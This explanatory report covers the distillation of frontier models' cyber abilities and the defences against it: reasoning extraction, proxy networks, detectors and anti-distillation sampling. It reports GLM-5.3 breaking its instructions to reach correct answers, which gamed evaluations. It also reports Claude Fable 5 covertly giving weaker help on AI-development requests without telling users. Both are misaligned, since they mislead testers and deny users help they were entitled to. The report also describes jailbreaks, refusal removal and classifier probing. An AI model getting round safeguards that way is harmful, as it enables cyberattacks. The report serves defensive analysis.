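The teacher, an Astra-class model, did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same pretrained model. One learned from the final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries that a customer sees. The other learned from the exact reasoning. After fine-tuning, both students went through a light round of reinforcement learning.

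OpenAI tested the student models on two sets of cyber tasks and varied how much text they could write while working, up to about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

| Test | Stage of training | Budget | Student with summaries | Student with exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | Highest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
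| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | Highest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Highest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Highest | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

After fine-tuning alone, the student model with exact reasoning usually did better than the other student. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead only at the highest inference budget and behind at the lower ones, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the lead as lasting "at higher inference budgets", which makes the result sound more robust than it was.

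Length is a likely explanation for the reversal. Griot and colleagues found that students that learn from full reasoning tend to write at length. A student that needs many steps will often use up a small budget before it finishes. With a budget about 32 times as large, the student with exact reasoning went from 13.6% to 36.0% on ExploitBench, while the other gained only about 8 points.

The highest token budget probably also matters most for attacks. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on a simulated network, and someone who wants a working browser exploit is unlikely to stop at 16,000.

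The study gives weaker support to the idea that hiding a model's reasoning keeps hacking ability from spreading. Reinforcement learning added more than the exact reasoning did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, more than twice what the student trained on the exact reasoning had scored before reinforcement learning. Someone copying a model can therefore make up for much of what the provider hides if they have a way to check answers. Both students learned from the same teacher, so the difference between them shows only what the exact reasoning added, not the full effect of distillation. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber abilities, and plans to repeat the work with other students and training methods.

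The teacher model's outputs came only from ordinary programming and defensive tasks, but the student models were tested partly on writing exploits. Someone copying a model may therefore never have to ask for anything that a cyber classifier would block.

### The dispute over how much distillation matters

The three US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused Chinese companies' development. Some independent analysts also consider it important, but describe it in more measured terms. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation alongside access to chips and industrial espionage as a way for China to catch up. It notes that a developer can choose which skills its model acquires by choosing what to ask the model it is copying, and how often.

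In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. He thinks copying lets rivals benefit from that work without spending a comparable amount. This explains why a company would want to distil, but not how much of the work passes into the student model. Some of the money went on experiments that failed or on abilities nobody has copied.

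The evidence for the student models' own contribution is mostly indirect. Gudibande and colleagues found that the starting model mattered more than the copied answers. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), of the AI company CTGT, reported a related result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They improved the financial reasoning of an American open-weight model by training it on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but a second copy trained on its own outputs reached the same score. At least in financial reasoning, the student seems to have needed practice more than a better teacher.

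The team that had recovered hidden reasoning by passing it to weaker models also looked for traces of distillation in the disputed models. Its members came from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, they asked several open-weight models 90 questions and supplied the first few words of a US model's hidden reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3 often continued with wording strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines, did not resemble the Claude model in this way.

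The contrast with Inkling suggests that capable models don't all reason in the same words. But the researchers wrote that they "cannot causally establish distillation", and the 2023 copies of ChatGPT had already shown that similar wording is a poor measure of ability. The result for DeepSeek also doesn't rebut Anthropic's newest accusation, because the paper is dated 10 August and DeepSeek would have had little time to train and release a model on the answers it allegedly collected in July.

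Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development, and says restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. He has a commercial interest in defending it, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in calling it theft. He is also arguing about whether distillation should be allowed, which doesn't depend much on how large its effect is.

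The evidence so far suggests that distillation can greatly improve a particular skill, especially if the student model is already strong and the copier can check the answers. Nobody has shown that a company could build a leading general model mainly by distillation.

### Why a copy may lack the original's safeguards

Someone who copies a model by distillation gets the model's answers but not its classifiers, which stay on the provider's computers. A refusal is useless as an example of how to solve a problem, so the person copying the model will usually discard it.

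Yu and colleagues tested whether refusals transfer along with a skill. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoids many questions that are politically sensitive in China. On 76 pairs of a sensitive question and a similar harmless one, it scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions. The student models that had learned finance from it stayed at the censorship level of the American model they started from.

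CTGT presents this as good news for American companies that want to use Chinese models as teachers. But the same would presumably happen to refusals that protect people. If a copyist collects only a model's programming answers, the student has little chance to learn when that model would decline to write an exploit. This is an inference, because the experiment dealt with political censorship, not hacking.

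Companies that copy a model can also transfer restrictions deliberately, as DeepSeek allegedly tried to do for political subjects. A company that wanted to prevent hacking could collect refusals in the same way, or use its own methods to train the student model to refuse.

A student model's safeguards therefore aren't necessarily weak because of distillation. Its developer may have failed to copy the teacher's refusals and then added too few of its own, or may have added reasonable safeguards that somebody removed after downloading the weights. Blocking distillation would not prevent such removal, which works equally well on an open-weight model built without any copied answers.

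### GLM-5.3

The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in August 2026. On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities and found it the most capable open-weight model in that field. Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview.

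GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly. In 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs websites' code, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, succeeded on none.

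Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from two flaws that were already public. That took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. The people involved were security researchers who knew what to ask for, so a beginner probably wouldn't get the same result for the same price.

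Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had accused it three weeks earlier of copying Claude, so results from outside testers are useful. Besides CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞. Irregular, which also tested Astra, reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded at attacks with several stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions to reach correct answers. Testers who don't check for such shortcuts could overrate the model.

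How much of this ability came from distillation is unknown. Zhipu's alleged campaign to copy cyber skills before the release could explain some of the improvement over GLM-5.2. The number of exchanges explains little, though. Anthropic attributes about seven times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to Zhipu, and more than three times as many to DeepSeek, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none of the 100 tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Either Zhipu chose its questions better or it developed much of the ability itself.

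#### Its safeguards

Zhipu said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also held back the model's weights for a time, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given that reason before.

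Of a model's safeguards, only the safety training comes with the downloaded weights. This training works against plain requests, and GLM-5.3 as released refused harmful ones about as often as Anthropic's models did. It was much less effective against people who tried to get around it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques succeeded against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Claude's safeguards include classifiers that a downloaded model doesn't have, so the results show more about what an attacker would face than about which company trained its model better.

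Anthropic then altered the weights to remove the refusals. Afterwards, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the Flash version 14%, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Tom's Hardware points out that people already share many open-weight models altered in this way, mainly for authorised security testing.

Zhipu seems to have trained its own refusals into GLM-5.3, so the model gives little support to the idea that copying transfers abilities but leaves safeguards behind. The refusals were easy to get around, and anyone with the weights could remove them. A stricter developer could have at least partly fixed the first problem, but to avoid the second it would have had to withhold the weights or release a less capable model.

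### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out in August, so on the Chrome test the best open-weight model was about four months behind. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would appear between January and April 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre gives a more cautious forecast of some time in 2027.

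The delay varies a lot with the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security tested seven models as the engine of its system for breaking into web applications. Each test application had 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. GLM-5.3 averaged 86%, level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed ones, although these figures leave out several parts of a full scan.

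The test doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up, because it included neither Claude nor Astra, and with only 14 flaws, the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first on this test despite scoring zero on Anthropic's much harder tasks, so attackers targeting ordinary web applications may not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

A shorter delay also helps defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A company that cannot get vetted access to Mythos or Astra can download GLM-5.3 and search its own software for flaws.

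### From a copied model to an attack

OpenAI warns that someone could distil a model's cyber abilities and then use the copy for attacks that the original would have refused to help with. The attacker does not have to do the copying. If a company distils a model for commercial reasons and publishes the weights, criminals can use the copy without opening a fraudulent account.

Attackers use open-weight models. APT28's malware PROMPTSTEAL used one of Alibaba's, but only to supply simple commands, and that model dates from 2024, before any of the campaigns Anthropic has measured. ARTEX can run on open-weight models, but it also works with hosted ones. Neither case shows attackers benefiting from an ability copied from a US model.

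The full GLM-5.3 needs far more computing power than a laptop has to run at a useful speed, according to Tom's Hardware. But attackers can rent that power or steal it, as UNC6508 did when it hosted a model on compromised cloud accounts.

A criminal group could also distil a narrow skill for itself. Gudibande and colleagues copied one with only 6,000 examples, and a group that wanted a model to write phishing messages could probably manage with a similar number. It would have little reason to, because open-weight models already write good ones. For rare skills such as exploiting a browser, the group would need a strong student model, a way to check the results and a teacher model that doesn't block the requests. Even Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable 5 when its cyber safeguards interfered.

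If an attacker uses a copied ability on a private machine, the model providers will have no log of it. Investigators might have to find the model on an exposed server, the way Google found exploit_agent, and then show that the ability came from copied answers rather than the developer's own training.

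## Fraudulent accounts, proxy networks and their detection

A provider has the best chance of stopping someone from copying its model while the copier is still collecting the model's answers. Copiers therefore try to hide who owns their accounts and how the accounts are connected.

Citing national security, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers therefore has to hide its identity, even if its requests look harmless.

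### Routes to a hosted model

The simplest route is to open accounts under false names. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups.

Opening thousands of accounts is a lot of work, so many copyists buy access from a proxy network. The copyist sends a request to the network's computers, which forward it under one of the network's accounts and pass back the answer. The provider sees an account and a network address that don't belong to the copyist. People in the Chinese resale market call these services transfer stations. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with a new one.

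These networks also buy access through cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Google controls access and handles billing even for the Google Cloud version that Anthropic operates. Anthropic may therefore see suspicious requests while Google has the payment records that would help identify the sender.

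Aggregators sell access to many companies' models through one connection. Many of their customers just want to switch easily between models, but the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that aggregators automatically obscure information about who sent a request. The agencies also accuse Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, some companies' software switches to another.

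Someone copying a model can also buy records of other people's conversations with it, as SenseTime allegedly did. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this practice is especially hard to stop because the original users were legitimate.

| Route | What the provider can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
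| Copyist's own accounts | Requests, payment details, network addresses | The real owner |
| Proxy network | The same, for each of the network's accounts | Which of the network's customers sent a request |
| Cloud platform | Varies with who runs the service | Often the payment and identity records |
| Aggregator | Heavy traffic from one business | The aggregator's customers |
| Shared subscription | One subscriber with unusually heavy use | How many people share it |
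| Purchased records | Ordinary customers' conversations | The later sale |

### Requests per account

A limit on each account's requests would stop some campaigns but hardly affect others. The table shows the average number of requests per account in each campaign.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 670 | – |
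| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 at the peak | 92 | 43,000 | 470 |
| Moonshot's relay of Kimi requests to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Requests to OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The figure of 43,000 requests per account is probably too high, because it is three months of requests divided by the number of accounts active at the peak, which leaves out any accounts that Anthropic had already banned or that Alibaba opened later. Usage also varied widely around the February average of 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot made 3.4 million of the February exchanges with only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 each.

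A limit of 500 requests a day per account would have cut Alibaba's peak traffic from nearly 3 million requests a day to 1.75 million, since its accounts averaged about 850 each. Alibaba could have made up the difference with another 2,500 accounts. The same limit would not have affected a typical account in Moonshot's relay or in the July campaign against OpenAI. To stop those accounts, a provider would have to allow only a few requests a day, and a programming agent can use that many in about a minute.

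A copyist can always spread the same number of daily requests over more accounts. The proxy network with 20,000 accounts could have carried Alibaba's average of 1.6 million requests a day at 80 per account, which is not unusual for a programmer who uses an agent. A limit on requests per account therefore works mainly by forcing the copyist to get more accounts, and it works much better if each new account is expensive or hard to open.

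The three US agencies recommend watching for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, and for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. These checks could catch shared subscriptions and some of Alibaba's heavier accounts, but not an account that sends two requests a day.

### Linking accounts

To find lightly used accounts, a provider has to recognise that they belong together. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many customers might write something similar, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

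A provider can compare accounts by the wording and timing of their requests, their payment methods and their network addresses. Each of these can match for innocent reasons. Customers of the same app send the same template, many programs start on the hour, one company card may pay for hundreds of employees, and a whole university may share a few addresses.

Combining signals greatly reduces the number of false matches between accounts. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in a thousand matched on wording by chance, wording alone would link about 500 million unrelated pairs. If chance matches on timing, payment and address were each just as rare, and all four signals were independent, fewer than one unrelated pair would be expected to match on all four.

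In practice, the signals that link accounts aren't independent. Colleagues in one office often share an address, a card and working hours, and may well use the same template. Proxy networks can also deliberately vary payment methods and addresses. A provider that links several accounts may learn only that they belong to a proxy network, not which of the network's customers was distilling the model.

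### Detecting extraction from the text of requests

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested how much a provider could learn from the wording alone. Their detector doesn't judge single requests. It compares a batch of recent requests with legitimate ones from the past:

1. The provider collects past requests that it believes to be legitimate.
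2. A small language model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places requests with similar meanings close together.
3. The provider gathers incoming requests into a window of 1,500. They can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.
4. The detector measures how much the window differs from a batch of 1,500 past requests. It repeats this with 20 batches and averages the results.
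5. If the average is above a threshold, the detector flags the whole window.

The measure of difference is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different past requests, y and y′ are two different requests from the window, and k is a similarity score that is near 1 for requests with almost the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. If the window contains the same mixture of requests as the past, all three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero.

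Suppose past requests have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. The requests in a window full of variations on one prompt might have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another, but only 0.28 to the past requests. The result is 0.30 + 0.50 − (2 × 0.28) = 0.24, even though no single request looks odd.

The researchers set the threshold without using any examples of attacks. They compared 1,000 pairs of batches of past legitimate requests and chose the value that 95% of the pairs fell below. In the tests, 0.3% of legitimate windows caused false alarms, compared with the roughly 5% expected from this threshold. Averaging over 20 batches seems to explain most of the difference, because it removes much of the random variation. With a single batch, the rate was 5.3%.

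#### Test results

The researchers tested the detector on fourteen combinations of extraction requests and normal ones. The extraction requests came from four published methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal requests included film reviews, news articles and medical conversations with a chatbot. Each combination had 50 legitimate windows and three repetitions, so the false-alarm rate of 0.3% corresponds to about six windows out of 2,100.

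| Attacker's share of the window | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25%, 50% or 100% | 100% |

Six other methods, adapted to the same task, all did worse overall. One, based on a statistic called Mahalanobis distance, found 70.5% of the windows in which only 5% of the traffic was attack traffic, but also flagged 14.2% of the legitimate ones. PRADA, a detector from 2019, had caught every attack on image classifiers in its original tests. When the researchers applied it to text in its original form, it did about as well as chance, flagging 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of legitimate users.

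The detector needs large windows. In tests on five of the combinations, it found 93.6% of windows with 10% attack traffic when each window held 1,500 requests, but only 4.8% when each held 100. An account in Moonshot's relay sent about 56 requests in ten days, so filling a window of 1,500 would take 27 such accounts, and 375 for the July campaign against OpenAI.

The provider could instead test a mixture of everyone's traffic, but the attacker's share might then be too small to detect. On a service with 100 million requests a day, Alibaba's average of 1.6 million would be 1.6% of the total, and the detector misses four in ten windows even when the share is 5%. The detector would probably be most useful after a provider has used payment or timing to find accounts that might belong together.

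#### Evasion and contaminated records

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose requests that resemble normal traffic. The researchers tested this with one extraction method, which they used to copy a classifier of film reviews. Detection of windows with 5% attack traffic fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The detector still caught every window with 10% or more attack traffic. The researchers acknowledge that a more determined attacker might avoid detection without reducing the copy's accuracy as much.

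A bigger practical problem may be attack traffic hidden among the past requests that the detector uses as examples of legitimate use. When 5% of those requests came from an attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of truly legitimate windows and only 0.3% of windows with 5% attack traffic. The attack had become part of what the detector treated as normal. If rivals have been copying a provider's model for months, its records could easily contain such requests.

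The test traffic was also much simpler than a real service's. It didn't include long conversations or programming agents' use of tools, and only the medical tests used real chatbot conversations as normal traffic. Film reviews are fairly easy to tell apart from text based on Wikipedia. A company that replays its own customers' requests, as Anthropic alleges Xiaomi did, would be much harder to detect because those requests come from ordinary users.

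### How many legitimate requests a detector blocks

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its safeguards against extraction of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and its classifier blocks 90% of distillers' requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. The table shows the results for three campaign sizes, taken from the daily volumes of Alibaba's campaign, Moonshot's relay and the July campaign against OpenAI.

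| Distillers' requests per day | Distillers' requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1.44 million | 98,400 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | About 100,000 | 79% |
| 8,000 | 7,200 | About 100,000 | 93% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three cases. It blocks about 100,000 legitimate requests every day whether or not anyone is distilling the model, so the smaller the campaign, the larger the share of blocks that are mistakes. If its false-positive rate were actually 0.01%, it would block about 10,000 legitimate requests a day.

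A single block is therefore poor grounds for banning an account. If mistakes were spread evenly, a customer who sends 1,000 legitimate requests a day would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong block each day.

Mistaken blocks probably cluster among certain customers. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, blocks for reasoning extraction usually come from prompts that ask the model to include its reasoning in the answer. Some legitimate software does this in every request, for example by asking for a "reasoning" field next to the result. Its owner could have many requests blocked while most other customers notice nothing.

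The 0.3% false-alarm rate of Liu, Guo and Dong's detector isn't directly comparable, because it applies to windows of 1,500 requests. At 100 million requests a day, the service would fill about 67,000 windows, and the detector would raise about 200 false alarms. Staff could perhaps check that many, but an alarm wouldn't identify which requests in the window were suspicious.

### Identity checks, bans and caps

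Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened identity checks for the education, research and startup programmes that fraudsters exploited most. Such checks make each account more expensive to obtain, which makes usage limits more effective. The checks do not address purchased records, and they work poorly if a real person passes the check and then rents out the account.

The French technology site Clubic reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Two hours of access can still be useful to a copyist. Alibaba, at its peak rate, would have collected about 250,000 exchanges in that time, 25 times as many as Jiang used in the small distillation experiment with Qwen. But if each group of accounts lasted only two hours, Alibaba would have needed about 600 groups to collect 151 million exchanges.

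According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds, so bans are routine.

Bans also cost Anthropic revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million if all were input and $20 million if all were output.

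Anthropic sees most distillation abuse on new accounts. It therefore applied some restrictions on the reuse of Claude's reasoning only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. This spared established customers some disruption but gave copyists a reason to buy or steal older accounts. With Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic extended the restrictions to accounts of any age. On several recent models, saved reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so a banned copyist can't simply continue a conversation from a new account.

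Since October, resellers and other platforms have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers each request is for, much as OpenAI's business customers can tell OpenAI. Anthropic can then ban one customer instead of the whole platform, provided the reseller identifies its customers honestly. A transfer station has no reason to do that and could invent as many customers as it likes.

In November, Anthropic also added a setting that lets an organisation accept requests only from approved network addresses. This makes a stolen API key much less useful to a proxy network, but only if the key's owner has turned the setting on.

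The Tribune lists usage caps among Anthropic's measures against persistent abusers. Blocked requests also count toward an account's normal usage limit. In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* still exempted requests blocked before Claude had written anything, so an attacker could keep trying without reaching the limit, but under the current version those requests count too.

### The charge for blocked requests

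Anthropic stopped charging for blocked requests on its own API on 2 June 2026, according to its *Claude Platform* (2026). On 24 September it began charging again, at the same rates as for other requests, for three categories: biological harm, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Customers pay in every category if Claude has written part of an answer before the block.

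Anthropic says the charge for blocked requests is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker can learn what a classifier blocks by sending many variations of a request and noting which ones get through. Before the charge, the blocked variations were free.

The charge for failed attempts is small for a large company. Input to Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens, so a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, and a million of them cost $10,000. An attempt that resends a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs $1. The charge probably discourages small groups and resellers more than a developer with a large training budget.

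Legitimate customers also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless biology and machine-learning work can trigger a block, and KultureGeek, another French technology site, writes that an innocent customer may find the charge hard to accept. If only one request in a thousand were wrongly blocked, the charge would add little to an average customer's bill. But a laboratory or software company whose normal requests resemble prohibited ones could pay repeatedly for answers it never receives. If it resends a blocked request to another Claude model, it pays for both attempts. Anthropic recommends no alternative model for blocks that concern reasoning, so those customers have to rewrite their prompts.

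Anthropic chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for requests that its cyber classifier blocks before any output, which suggests this classifier makes more mistakes.

The category for competing AI models was already controversial. In June, Claude Fable 5 gave weaker help with some requests about developing advanced models without notifying the user. Anthropic made the restriction visible after researchers objected (Fortune, 2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it apologised and said it had hidden the restriction partly because people can probe visible safeguards. Charging for blocked requests makes this probing more expensive while leaving the restriction visible. But Anthropic also earns money when its classifier wrongly blocks a customer's request, and customers have only the company's own measurements of how often that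 happens.

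## Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

A provider that can't tell which accounts are being used to copy its model can still make its answers less useful for training. It can hide the model's reasoning, or change the answers in ways meant to hurt a student model more than a human reader. These measures affect every customer unless the provider applies them only to suspicious accounts.

### What customers see of the reasoning

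OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that summaries reduce waiting time as well as limiting extraction. It also cites a leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed that Anthropic summarises what the agent writes between tool calls.

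The model still needs the full reasoning later. A hosted model has no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the conversation each time. An agent repairing a program works better if it can also read why it rejected earlier fixes. The provider could store this reasoning, but some customers don't let it keep their data, so it gives their software an encrypted copy to send back. Outside researchers reported weaknesses in OpenAI's version of this system in 2026, and according to The Tribune, the company confirmed them and closed a route to the hidden text.

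Customers pay for reasoning they cannot read. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to this mainly because the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning. A customer who can't see it may let the agent run until it does damage. He concedes that a model's reasoning isn't always reliable. Customers still see the agent's commands and a summary, but the summary can leave out a sentence that would have worried them.

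Some of the newer protections also restrict what customers' software can do. If the software edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. Legitimate programs sometimes make such edits, for instance to shorten a long conversation, and the model then has to continue without that reasoning. Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Some developers had to adapt their products, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

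### The providers' results

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic cited "early evidence" that its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by around 90 to 99%. The company was banning accounts faster and had limited the movement of saved reasoning between accounts. It had also stopped older Claude models, which have weaker protections, from reading the reasoning of newer ones, and added a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts.

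Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design built against other kinds of misuse. A low-compute check of the model's internal activations screens all traffic, and a more powerful classifier examines only the exchanges that look suspicious. This adds about 1% to the compute required. The distillation classifier may work in a similar way. Anthropic considers it roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

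The main weakness of Anthropic's figure is that the company can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers switched to a method its systems miss, the count would fall even though the copying continued. KultureGeek notes that distillers may also have moved to another provider.

Cutting the data tenfold also doesn't necessarily make student models ten times worse. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of questions from 100 to 10,000, the accuracy of students trained by plain fine-tuning hardly changed. Those students were already capable models and learned from ordinary answers, so the result may not hold for a company that collects difficult reasoning on a huge scale.

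In an internal OpenAI test, six attacker models tried to extract protected reasoning and adapted their attempts to the system's responses, according to OKdiario. Some attempts targeted reasoning from an earlier request, and others targeted reasoning from the request in progress. The table's last column is the reciprocal of the new success rate.

| Reasoning targeted | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts now needed per success |
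|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 111 |

Even with a success rate as low as 0.9%, a large campaign could work if nobody interrupted it. Jiang's small distillation experiment used 10,000 answers. Collecting that many pieces of reasoning would take about 1.1 million attempts, which is less than one day of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. However, so many failed attempts should be easy to notice, and OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts.

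The rates are averages, so one attacker could have succeeded much more often than the others. If the six models made the same number of attempts and only one succeeded, its success rate on current requests would be 5.4%. The test also compares two different models, so it doesn't separate the effect of the new safeguards from other changes in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is also adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

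Both companies measured their own defences. To check OpenAI's result, outside testers would need to run their own attack methods against the old and new safeguards on the same model. They would also need the true reasoning for comparison, because a model asked for its hidden reasoning may invent something plausible. To check Anthropic's, an auditor would need logs from before and after the change, including a random sample of traffic that Anthropic had not flagged. Better still, testers could secretly run distillation campaigns of a known size and see how much of them Anthropic counted.

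### Changing the text

A provider can also let the copyist collect full answers but make them poor training material. Three published methods intervene at different points:

- **Defensive output generation (DOGe)** fine-tunes the teacher so that it writes text a student learns less from.
- **Antidistillation sampling (ADS)** leaves the teacher's weights alone and changes how the software picks each token.
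- **Trace rewriting** lets the teacher write normally, then rewrites its reasoning before the customer receives it.

ADS has the most explicit rule. It shifts the teacher's probabilities towards tokens that would make a student worse. In simplified form, the new probability of token y is proportional to

p(y) · exp(λ · d(y))

Here p(y) is the teacher's normal probability, d(y) is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't know which student the copyist is training, so it estimates the harm on a small stand-in model.

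If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their estimated harms are 0, 1 and 2, then setting λ to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21. The software picks the teacher's preferred token much less often, so the customer's answer gets worse too. Libon and colleagues report that at moderate settings, ADS cuts the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%, a loss that a customer who depends on correct calculations would probably not accept.

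DOGe would also affect everyone who uses the retrained model, unless the provider runs a second version for trusted customers. Trace rewriting can leave the final answer unchanged, but it adds a step to every request, and customers who check the reasoning would be reading an altered record. Customers who already see only a summary would lose less.

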